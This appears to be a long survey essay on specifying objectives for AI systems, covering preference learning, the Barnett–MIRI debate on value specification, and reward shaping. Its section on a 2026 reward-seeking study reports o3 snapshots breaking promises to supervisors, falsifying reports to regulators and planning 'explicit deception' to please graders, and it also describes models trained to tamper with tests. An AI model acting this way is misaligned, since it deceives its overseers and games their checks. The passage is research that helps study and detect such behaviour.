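Most studies of preference queries have the same limit. Researchers need a known objective to compare the learned reward with, so they tell participants what to want. The studies still show how well a few choices can convey such an objective.

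In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to teach two robots. One was meant to carry things across a table without passing over electronics, and the other to make deliveries without using asphalt roads. Participants answered six comparisons per task under each of three methods for choosing which pairs to show. The new method, CRED, samples several rewards that fit the answers so far, plans the best route under each, and shows the two routes whose comparison should be most informative. It also changes the environment, for instance by moving objects on the table, to bring out differences between the candidate rewards.

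With CRED, the learned reward's median correlation with the stated objective was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the delivery task. The correlations were 0.75 and 0.57 with choices from random routes in random environments, and 0.51 and 0.38 with a method modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues. The difference between CRED and random routes wasn't statistically significant on the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer.

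Six choices from the same people can convey an objective well or badly, depending on the questions. Finding good questions takes a lot of computation but none of the participants' time. This looks like a real saving, provided engineers have already listed the features that might matter, as they had here. A few results on the table task were far from the rest, and Tung and colleagues suspect some participants hadn't followed the instructions.

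*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) examined what people pay attention to when they choose. Twelve participants taught a simulated arm to carry a mug of coffee upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. Participants answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks in each of four conditions. In half the conditions, the system first told them which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. This improved the learned reward and lowered participants' reported workload.

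The researchers had given the system the correct list of uncertain features, which a real system would have to work out for itself. Focusing people's attention also has a drawback. In simulations, answers based on one feature alone didn't show how to balance it against the others, and one participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature.

Merker and colleagues also compared their participants with 12 other people who had taught a robot by moving its arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, choosing between clips scored 3.8 for physical demand, against 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in groups this small. Choosing clearly saved physical effort, but it is still unclear whether it saved mental effort, which matters more for artifacts that people use at a desk.

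People's choices can also depart from the stated objective. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The screen showed each clip's score under the task's true reward, as a guide for close calls. Even so, in one kind of comparison given as an example in the paper, most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

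Those volunteers were wrong if the official reward is the objective. But they may have wanted a tidy movement, which the formula left out. In that case, their choices were closer to the intended objective than the "true" reward was. Studies that score people against a formula will count the choices as human error either way.

Real errors in judgements can do a lot of damage. Cao and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press a button, using an artificial judge whose answers they sometimes reversed at random. A standard preference method succeeded only 16.0 percent of the time when 10 percent of the answers were reversed, and 2.3 percent when 15 percent were. When they added a rough hand-written reward, based on a couple of distances, and had the network learn only a correction to it, success rose to 98.8 and 46.0 percent respectively. Like the repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues,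 this combines a description that takes little effort to write with a limited number of judgements, which seems more promising than using judgements alone.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Turning choices into rewards requires an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, assuming that people add up the value of what happens in each clip and prefer the clip with the larger total, apart from random mistakes. They encouraged contractors to choose this way by telling them to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

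People might instead judge how good the decisions were. Suppose a clip shows a driver who runs a red light and gets home sooner without hitting anyone. Somebody who judges results may prefer it to a clip of a driver who waits, while somebody who judges decisions will not. If the system is wrong about which of these people are judging, it can learn the wrong reward from sincere answers.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, tries to bring people closer to the system's assumption by changing the question they are asked. One experiment used a task where luck affected the outcome. A question worded to suit a results-based model, which counts how much a clip improves the expected return, led to near-optimal behaviour more often than a control question did. A question worded to suit a decision-based model, which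 uses regret, did better than the control with larger datasets but the same or worse with smaller ones.

Rewording a question adds almost no work per comparison. But the designers have to decide which way of judging suits their purpose, and the people answering have to judge in a way that may not come naturally to them. This is expert work on the specification, even though nobody writes a reward function.

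Some errors occur however the question is worded. Dragan notes that people who don't know the facts may prefer an answer that sounds convincing to one that is factual, and that someone with an addiction may approve in the moment of a reply that feeds it. Keeping a system uncertain about the reward, as in inverse reward design, can prevent some mistakes. According to Dragan, this helps with accidental patterns in the data but not with systematically biased feedback.

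More data doesn't help with bias either. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The Bradley–Terry model will give the wrong answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A million more comparisons from the same judges would only make that estimate more precise. Somebody has to check the answers against the facts to find the error, and that takes the expertise the judges lacked.

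## The view that a trained model already knows most of what people mean

Hand-written rewards and learned reward models both start with almost no information. Hopper's reward network had no information about backflips until a person compared clips for it. A language model has been trained on countless descriptions of backflips, house fires and worried relatives before anyone gives it a task. Unlike the owner of the Outcome Pump, someone who asks it how to get their mother out of a burning building doesn't have to rule out explosions.

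People who hold this view conclude that a short instruction can now replace a full description, just as a trained cook needs only the name of a sauce to make it.

### How much is left to say

In the formal version of the claim, V is somebody's values, meaning all the judgements they would make about outcomes, and M is a trained model. K(V) and K(M) are their algorithmic complexities, and K(V | M) is the conditional complexity of V given M, or the length of the shortest program that produces V when it can use M for free. Then

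K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + c

where c is a small constant. To see why, take the shortest program that produces M and attach the shortest one that gets from M to V. Together they produce V, so the shortest program for V can't be longer than the pair plus the few instructions that join them. The developer has already produced M by training it, so people need to supply only K(V | M).

The inequality allows K(V | M) to be small but doesn't prove that it is. It would also hold for a file of random noise as large as M, which would be useless for telling a machine what anyone wants. K(V | M) is small only if M contains much of the information in V. There is good reason to expect that it does, because human writing is full of people thanking, blaming, suing and forgiving one another, and it is hard to predict such text well without tracking what they care about.

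Suppose writing out V takes a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and the model contains a million concepts, one of which matches V. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, picking out that concept takes 20 bits, which is less than three characters of plain text.

But somebody has to know which 20 bits to send. The model will also contain close neighbours of V, such as what people say they want, what they approve of when they see it, and what earns a high score in training. "Do what we would want" could pick out any of them. To tell them apart, people need cases on which the candidates disagree, and a reliable answer for each case. If every case rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 cases are enough, which is still far less work than writing a gigabyte. But no number of cases will separate two candidates that agree on every case people can check. Dragan's restaurant customer faces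 this problem when approving of a reservation without knowing that the system hacked the booking software.

### Barnett's argument

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) put a version of this view to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had warned for years that human values would be hard to specify. Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was evidence that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had expected.

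Barnett's claim is about what MIRI called *value identification*, which means producing an explicit function that people can consult to tell whether any outcome is good or bad. A system that understands values isn't enough, because it might lie about them or stay silent, and then people couldn't use its understanding. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected its successors to provide an adequate function, meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He doesn't argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, or accuse MIRI of predicting that AI systems would fail to understand people.

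Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares to show that MIRI had treated this as a separate and difficult problem. Soares discussed the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quotes an entry from Arbital, a website that hosted much of MIRI's writing, that comes close to the argument about conditional complexity. According to the entry, a function that works out V from the available evidence could plausibly be much shorter than V itself, but as of 2017 critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal for such a function.

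Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they reached general human-level intelligence, which would be too late for that understanding to help. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to have the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

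The argument returned in 2026 in discussion of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. One commenter argued that a safe wish no longer has to contain an entire human morality once a system has read trillions of words about what people value, including how they rescue relatives from fires. Ordinary language is then the best way to refer to what the system has learned. Writing out human values by hand would take roughly a gigabyte, or about 2,000 novels, by the same commenter's estimate. A constitution is far shorter, but it may not settle hard cases.

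### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

In the discussion below Barnett's post, Yudkowsky argued that the hard part is shaping what a system prefers, not giving it accurate beliefs, a point he later added to his essay on wishes. He argued that a complicated target is harder to get into a system's preferences than a simple one. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but can't be built for other reasons.

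Defenders of MIRI's position argue that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong preferences, because false beliefs worsen a system's predictions, while a system with the wrong preferences can predict just as well as one with the right ones. Critics answered that developers choose what training penalises, so they can correct bad conduct in the same way as bad predictions. The critics are right about conduct, but a system that behaves well because good behaviour scores well gets the same score as one that behaves well for the intended reason, so training on those scores does not favour the second.

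Bensinger asked how anyone would use good language understanding to make a superintelligent system safe. For MIRI, he wrote, the main problem is aiming such a system at any specific goal. Another reply pointed out that very little code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. The comparison seems a little unfair to Barnett. As others objected, a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers can build a language model into the system whose choices it judges.

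A more technical objection in the same discussion is that a good model makes human values easy to refer to, but makes everything else easier to refer to as well. If training tends to settle on the simplest goal that fits the data, given the concepts the model already has, it will probably settle on the intended goal only if that goal is simpler than its rivals. In the invented example, cutting V from 8 billion bits to 20 doesn't help if "whatever earns a high score" takes only 15 bits. If each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the rival is 32 times as likely.

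Yudkowsky also doubted that everyday morality is the right thing to extract. He would rather give a powerful system values such as keeping its impact low, which he thinks are missing from the training text because humans don't have them. Another commenter replied that people do write about these ideas, so a model can learn them. The commenter seems right on this narrow point, since people can describe values they don't hold.

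Barnett answered that he had never claimed that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. In a later exchange he argued that a usable function would help anyway, because developers would only have to make a system care about that function, which is simple to refer to however complicated its contents are. Without it, they would have to make the system care about something enormously complicated. Yudkowsky objected that a function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, a system that cares about the button could drug the person or take control of the button. Barnett expects people to stay in control of supervision, partly because evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it and partly because other AI tools can help.

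Barnett and MIRI's defenders both accept that language models can give sensible verdicts on ordinary outcomes, and that this doesn't by itself make any system pursue good ones. They disagree about how much easier the verdicts make the remaining job. Barnett thinks human-level judgement is a reasonable standard for the function. MIRI's defenders think a powerful system optimising for people's answers about what is good would find terrible outcomes that still get approving answers. A low error rate on ordinary questions can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how exploitable the function is.

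Some people reject the sharp line between knowing and caring. In the discussion, Stephen McAleese pointed out that developers can build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so everything the language model has learned is available to the reward model. That explains how knowledge could get into the training signal, although the reward model may learn to use only some of it. Vojta Kovarik, also in the discussion, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but not robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, stop users from talking models out of their rules. This framing is useful because it makes caring a matter of degree that people can test.

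MIRI hasn't softened its view. *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that human concepts might get tangled up in an AI system's drives, but maintains that most ways of getting something people care about into those drives would still end badly, because caring in exactly the right way is "a narrow target".

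### Teaching models that graders and people disagree

When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the developers' intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two by teaching models that graders and other parties want opposite things, then checking whose preference the models followed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

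The researchers instilled beliefs about these preferences through training. A prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognise a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a transcript in which a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. The researchers described fictional worlds in which each party had a known preference, and a language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what each party prefers but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the trained model couldn't just imitate what it had read.

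Each test uses two copies of a model. One learns that the grader prefers some feature f and that another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the opposing party. The opposing party is essential because when the researchers changed beliefs about one party at a time, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

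Højmark and colleagues tested four snapshots from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The first tests used matters of taste in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a made-up EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model hadn't just become more sensitive to authority in general.

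They then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty. After learning the reverse, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. The rates for an early snapshot were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

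In one transcript, the late snapshot recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and plans to make the promise and break it, which it calls "explicit deception". The researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is, but it is a clear example of a model that represents what its developers want and plans to do something else.

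The 9 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. In that condition the model usually kept its promise, but it had learned that leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. It seems to have been honest because it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only those results might conclude that training had instilled honesty.

In another transcript, the distinction between what the model knows and what it pursues is less clear. The model recalls which quotation marks the grader prefers but not which ones the leadership prefers, so part of the gap could come from what it recalls rather than whose preferences it chooses to follow. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later snapshots were better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and concluded that neither this nor the other alternatives they examined adequately explained the rise.

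They also checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests. On a question of coding style, the average gap was 86 points for the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points against 2. The documents didn't mention tampering with tests, so the gpt-oss model seems to have learned a general tendency to please graders, not just that one behavior. The method did less well on a model that the researchers had trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, which they attribute mainly to weak training.

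The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots weren't the o3 that OpenAI released. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. It is also unclear how long the method will keep working. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether it works only because developers don't yet use it during training, so models haven't learned to distrust such documents. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether it will work on more capable models.

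### Where the work has gone

Stating intent now takes much less work for anything people often write about. Someone who asks for a polite letter of complaint doesn't have to define politeness, and nobody else has to define it for them. This reduces the specification burden rather than relocating it, because the model learned the concept from text people wrote for other reasons.

Making a system act on the intended objective is a separate task from specifying it, and developers already faced that task when they wrote rewards as formulas. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct and easy to write, but the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Developers who replace a formula with a sentence therefore save the work of writing the formula, but they still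 have to make the system act on the objective.

However, that problem may have become harder. The coin-collecting agent probably had no concept of a grader, but a language model does. The knowledge that lets it understand a short instruction also lets it pursue a different target, satisfying the grader, which matches the intended one almost perfectly during training. If the o3 results are typical, more reinforcement learning pushes models towards satisfying the grader.

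Checking for this takes expert work. For the coding-style tests alone, the researchers trained 36 altered copies of each o3 snapshot, or 144 in total. They vetted every fictional world by hand and revised the method extensively before it gave reliable results. When the method finds no gap in a new model, they can't be sure whether the model is fine or the test has failed. But because the check is of the model rather than of any particular instruction, they don't have to repeat it for every user's request.

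The specification burden on users has therefore fallen, but developers now have to establish that the model acts on what it understands. The total burden is almost certainly lower for a letter of complaint, since the user can read the letter before sending it. Nobody has shown that it is also lower for an agent that works unattended after heavy training against graders.

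## Can hand-written rewards keep hints for learning apart from the goal?

Advocates of newer artifacts claim that these reduce the specification burden compared with a hand-written reward function, so it matters how often hand-written rewards go wrong and why. One reason they go wrong is that engineers usually use a single formula both to define the goal and to give the agent enough encouragement along the way to learn. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise defines many tasks exactly, but an agent that starts out acting at random may almost never receive the 1. Engineers therefore add rewards for apparent progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, and these hints can change what the agent ends up doing.

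### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write a reward for a very small task. Most were PhD students, and most of the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. In the task, an agent moves around a grid, four by four for most participants, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry.

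The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants added hints, and 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. An agent that perfectly maximised such a reward would do worse on the real goal than it could have.

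Many of these failures depended on the layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards were correct, but only 47 percent were when the two were as far apart as possible. A participant who happened to test on the easy layouts could have missed the problem.

The most common mistake was to score each state by how good it is to be in. According to Booth and colleagues, 83 percent of participants talked about the reward this way. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1 for being both, as the worst. Thinking that quenching thirst mattered more than sating hunger, the participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for the reverse. Training maximises the sum of rewards over time, so although these scores are a reasonable way to rate individual states, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever.

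A rough calculation for the widest layout, where food and water are nine steps apart, shows why. The agent eats for about ten steps at 1 point each before it gets thirsty. It then walks nine steps to the water at −1 each and nine steps back at 0.3 each. That comes to about 4 points in 28 steps, and less if it gets thirsty again on the way back, as it usually does. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 on about ten of every eleven steps and −1 on the other, or about 5 points over the same 28 steps.

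To avoid this, a designer has to think about how long the agent will spend in each state, which depends on the layout and on what the agent learns to do. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate. One who did still wrote a reward that fails when the food and water are far apart.

Trial and error also led participants to fit their rewards to whichever algorithm and settings they were using. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, and retrained agents on every reward they had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a discarded reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 on the true measure over the course of training and submitted one that scored 1,031.

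That test is rather lenient about what counts as overfitting, since a discarded reward has to win with only one of three algorithms. The same paper has firmer evidence from a computer experiment without participants. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So changing the settings may mean redoing much of the work of tuning the reward.

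This evidence comes from one toy task and one hour of work. But the participants knew the goal exactly and had only four numbers to choose, and both made their job easier than most real reward design.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

Published rewards for self-driving cars have similar flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. At least 13 of the rewards contained hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers the reviewers studied closely used hints, and none of those eight explained which parts of the reward were hints and which were the goal.

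Knox and colleagues then checked the totals that the rewards give to some simple outcomes, which they could calculate for nine of the rewards. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to a car that stays parked.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before each of the nine rewards would favour leaving it parked. Even the strictest would still favour driving at about 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimated for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. Only one of the nine, written for a racing game, had a reason not to meet real-world safety standards.

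A possible defence of a light penalty for crashing is that a heavy one can teach a beginner agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper weight as the driving improves. The light penalty is then a temporary hint, and the engineers still have to write down how bad a crash really is.

### Checking a reward against an expert's ranking

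A designer can catch some of these errors before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert ranks some examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples by total reward, and the score measures how well the rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

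score = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so it runs from −1 to 1. In their driving example, a reward function gives 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. Those three are in the right order. Now add a driver who crashes on one trip in ten. This driver's average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked, though most people would rather the car stayed where it was. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the right order and one is reversed, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

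Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the hunger-and-thirst task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the score and 93 percent of the time with it, and they reported a lower workload when they had the score. But the score needs an expert's ranking of 12 examples, which the researchers generated from the known goal. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that their timings leave out the work of producing such a ranking.

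In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Six of them saw the score after every change, and five saw only the total reward for each example. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time in the group that saw the score and 20 percent of the time in the other group. With groups this small, the real difference could be much larger or smaller.

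The score didn't save much tuning. Participants who had it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. The score also depended on 148 comparisons between video clips, which one of the researchers made by hand, acting as the expert. Anyone who has those comparisons can skip the tuning and train a reward model on them, as the 2026 study later does. The score improved the practitioners' rewards, but part of the improvement came from the researcher's judgements.

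### Hints that cancel out

An older method deals with the hints directly. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it circled the starting point and collected the reward on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write hints that can't have this effect.

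In a small example, an agent starts in state s0 and can move to s1. From s1 it can move back or go on to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and no hints, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9, because the reward arrives on the second step.

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 each time the agent enters s1, to encourage it in the right direction. Finishing is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. But an agent that goes back and forth between s0 and s1 collects the bonus on every other step forever, which is worth

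0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

so the best policy never reaches the goal. A smaller bonus would be safe. With γ = 0.9, any bonus below about 0.21 leaves finishing as the better choice. But if somebody later changes γ to 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02, and a bonus of 0.1 that used to be harmless now produces endless looping.

Ng and colleagues instead give each state s a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising it looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

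F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore gains reward for moving to a more promising state and loses reward for moving back. In the example, let Φ(s1) be 0.5 and let Φ be 0 everywhere else. Moving from s0 to s1 earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Moving back one step later loses 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45, so every lap adds up to 0, and so does looping forever. Finishing earns 0.45 for the first move and 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45 for the second. The total is 0.9, the same as without the hints.

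This works for any task and any potential. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on for the potentials of the states that the agent visits in turn. The discounted total of its hints is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The first bracket contains γΦ₁ and the second contains −γΦ₁, so they cancel. In the same way, γ²Φ₂ cancels with −γ²Φ₂, and so on for each later pair, which leaves −Φ₀ and the last term. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the last term to 0. The last term is also 0 if the task ends in a state whose potential is 0, so in both cases only −Φ₀ remains.

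Φ₀ depends only on where the agent starts, so the hints change every policy's value from that starting point by the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, therefore stays the same as long as they all start from the same state or the same random mix of states. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer therefore has to know more about the environment to use such a change safely.

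So a designer can keep the hints apart from the goal by writing a plain reward for the goal and putting the hints into the potential, where mistakes can't change which policy is best. In Brooks's terms, this separates an essential difficulty, deciding what one wants, from an accidental one, getting algorithms to learn from rare rewards.

### A hint is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what such hints do to a learner. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, the widely used Q-learning algorithm corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error

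r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the actions available in the new state s′.

If one agent receives potential-based hints, and another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s, both make the same correction after the same experience. The hint adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's error through r. The same amount enters the second agent's error through the Q-values, because its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), respectively. The second agent's entries stay higher by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest value. Agents that choose by comparing actions will therefore behave identically.

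A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overrides it. A bad guess slows learning. In the example, a potential of −5 for s1 would subtract 4.5 from the agent's reward for its first move towards the goal and make up for it on the second. Finishing would still be worth 0.9, but after one such penalty the agent might try everything else before going to s1 again. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are too low, the time an agent needs just to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

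The best potential is the true value of each state under optimal play. In the example, those values are 1 for s1 and 0.9 for s0. The shaped reward is then 0 for each correct move and −0.19 for going back, so the agent can tell immediately whether it has made a mistake. But anyone who can write down those values has already solved the task, so designers use rough estimates instead. For a grid where moves succeed about 80 percent of the time, Klassen's slides give an estimate from the 1999 paper, which is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

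Using even an ideal potential takes some expertise. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the ideal potential for a grid of 25 by 25 squares. When its Q-values started at 0.01, it learned quickly. When they started at 1 or at −1, it still hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Starting too high makes the agent try every action before it sticks with a good one, and starting too low can make it keep repeating the first bad action it tries. They suggest adding a constant to the potential to compensate, but this can create wrong incentives around the states where the task ends.

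### Where the guarantee stops

Designers most often make mistakes with those final states. The cancellation works only if the last potential is 0. Suppose s1 in the example also has a second exit that ends the task and gives no reward, and the designer assigns that exit a potential of 2. Leaving through it now earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, while reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent takes the wrong exit. Müller and Kudenko point out that when a time limit cuts training short, the state the agent is in must also count as having a potential of 0.

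Another condition is that the hints must grade states, as a potential does, but people often give advice about actions, such as "go right or down". Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that it may be difficult or even impossible for a person to turn their advice into a potential. A version of the method does accept potentials for actions, but the agent may choose wrongly unless it adds the potential back when choosing an action.

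Researchers had published a way to convert any advice into a potential automatically, with a proof that this left the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed that the advice could lead an agent to a worse policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative makes the agent follow the advice at first and then phases it out completely. Specialists missed the error for years, which casts a little doubt on the view that a formula can keep hints apart from the goal.

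Preserving the goal can also make hints less useful. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that agents usually get a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of making the bonus safe, including the phasing-out method, but none beat the plain bonus. They proved that some safe hints can't be written as potentials, and built a method that changes the bonus only when it would make a worse action look better. This method did beat the plain bonus, but it relies on the agent's own estimates of which action is better, which may be wrong.

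These difficulties may partly explain why the idea hasn't replaced ordinary shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most studies of the idea have used grids and other simple systems, while roboticists mainly use standard hints.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the original reward is right. Potential-based hints would have left OpenAI's racing boat circling in its lagoon, because circling was the best way to maximise the game's score. Müller and Kudenko make the related point that, in tasks with a goal state, the incentive to finish has to come from the original reward, since shaping can't create it.

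Within those limits, separating the hints does reduce the burden, because a less reliable source can supply them. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a person types a short description of the goal, and a small vision-language model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to that goal. A network learns the potential from those comparisons. The small model makes mistakes, but they affect only how fast the agent learns. If its comparisons supplied the whole reward, the same mistakes could teach the agent the wrong task. The method still needs a correct signal for success, which its simulated environments provide but somebody would have to build for a real robot.

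### Handing the writing to a language model

Language models can also write the whole reward, hints and goal together. The model reads a description of the task, and often the environment's source code, and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each, then gives the model the results and prompts it to improve the rewards. This automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed, and does it much faster than a person could. In one round of a button-pressing task for a robot, one of the model's eight rewards produced an agent that succeeded 89 percent of the time, while another's agent never succeeded.

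That example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BIRD. Researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh put 14 published methods into a common framework and compared six of them on simulated robotics tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. REvolve was the strongest method on three of the four sets of tasks, but the other methods were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped.

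They then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, ERA-U and ERA-S. ERA-U never uses the benchmark's score and relies on Claude to judge images of the agent's behaviour. On the four tasks they used to develop it, ERA-U scored 0.21 higher than the method they started from, on a scale from 0 to 1. ERA-S is the same except that it uses a score supplied with the benchmark to choose between rewards. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second.

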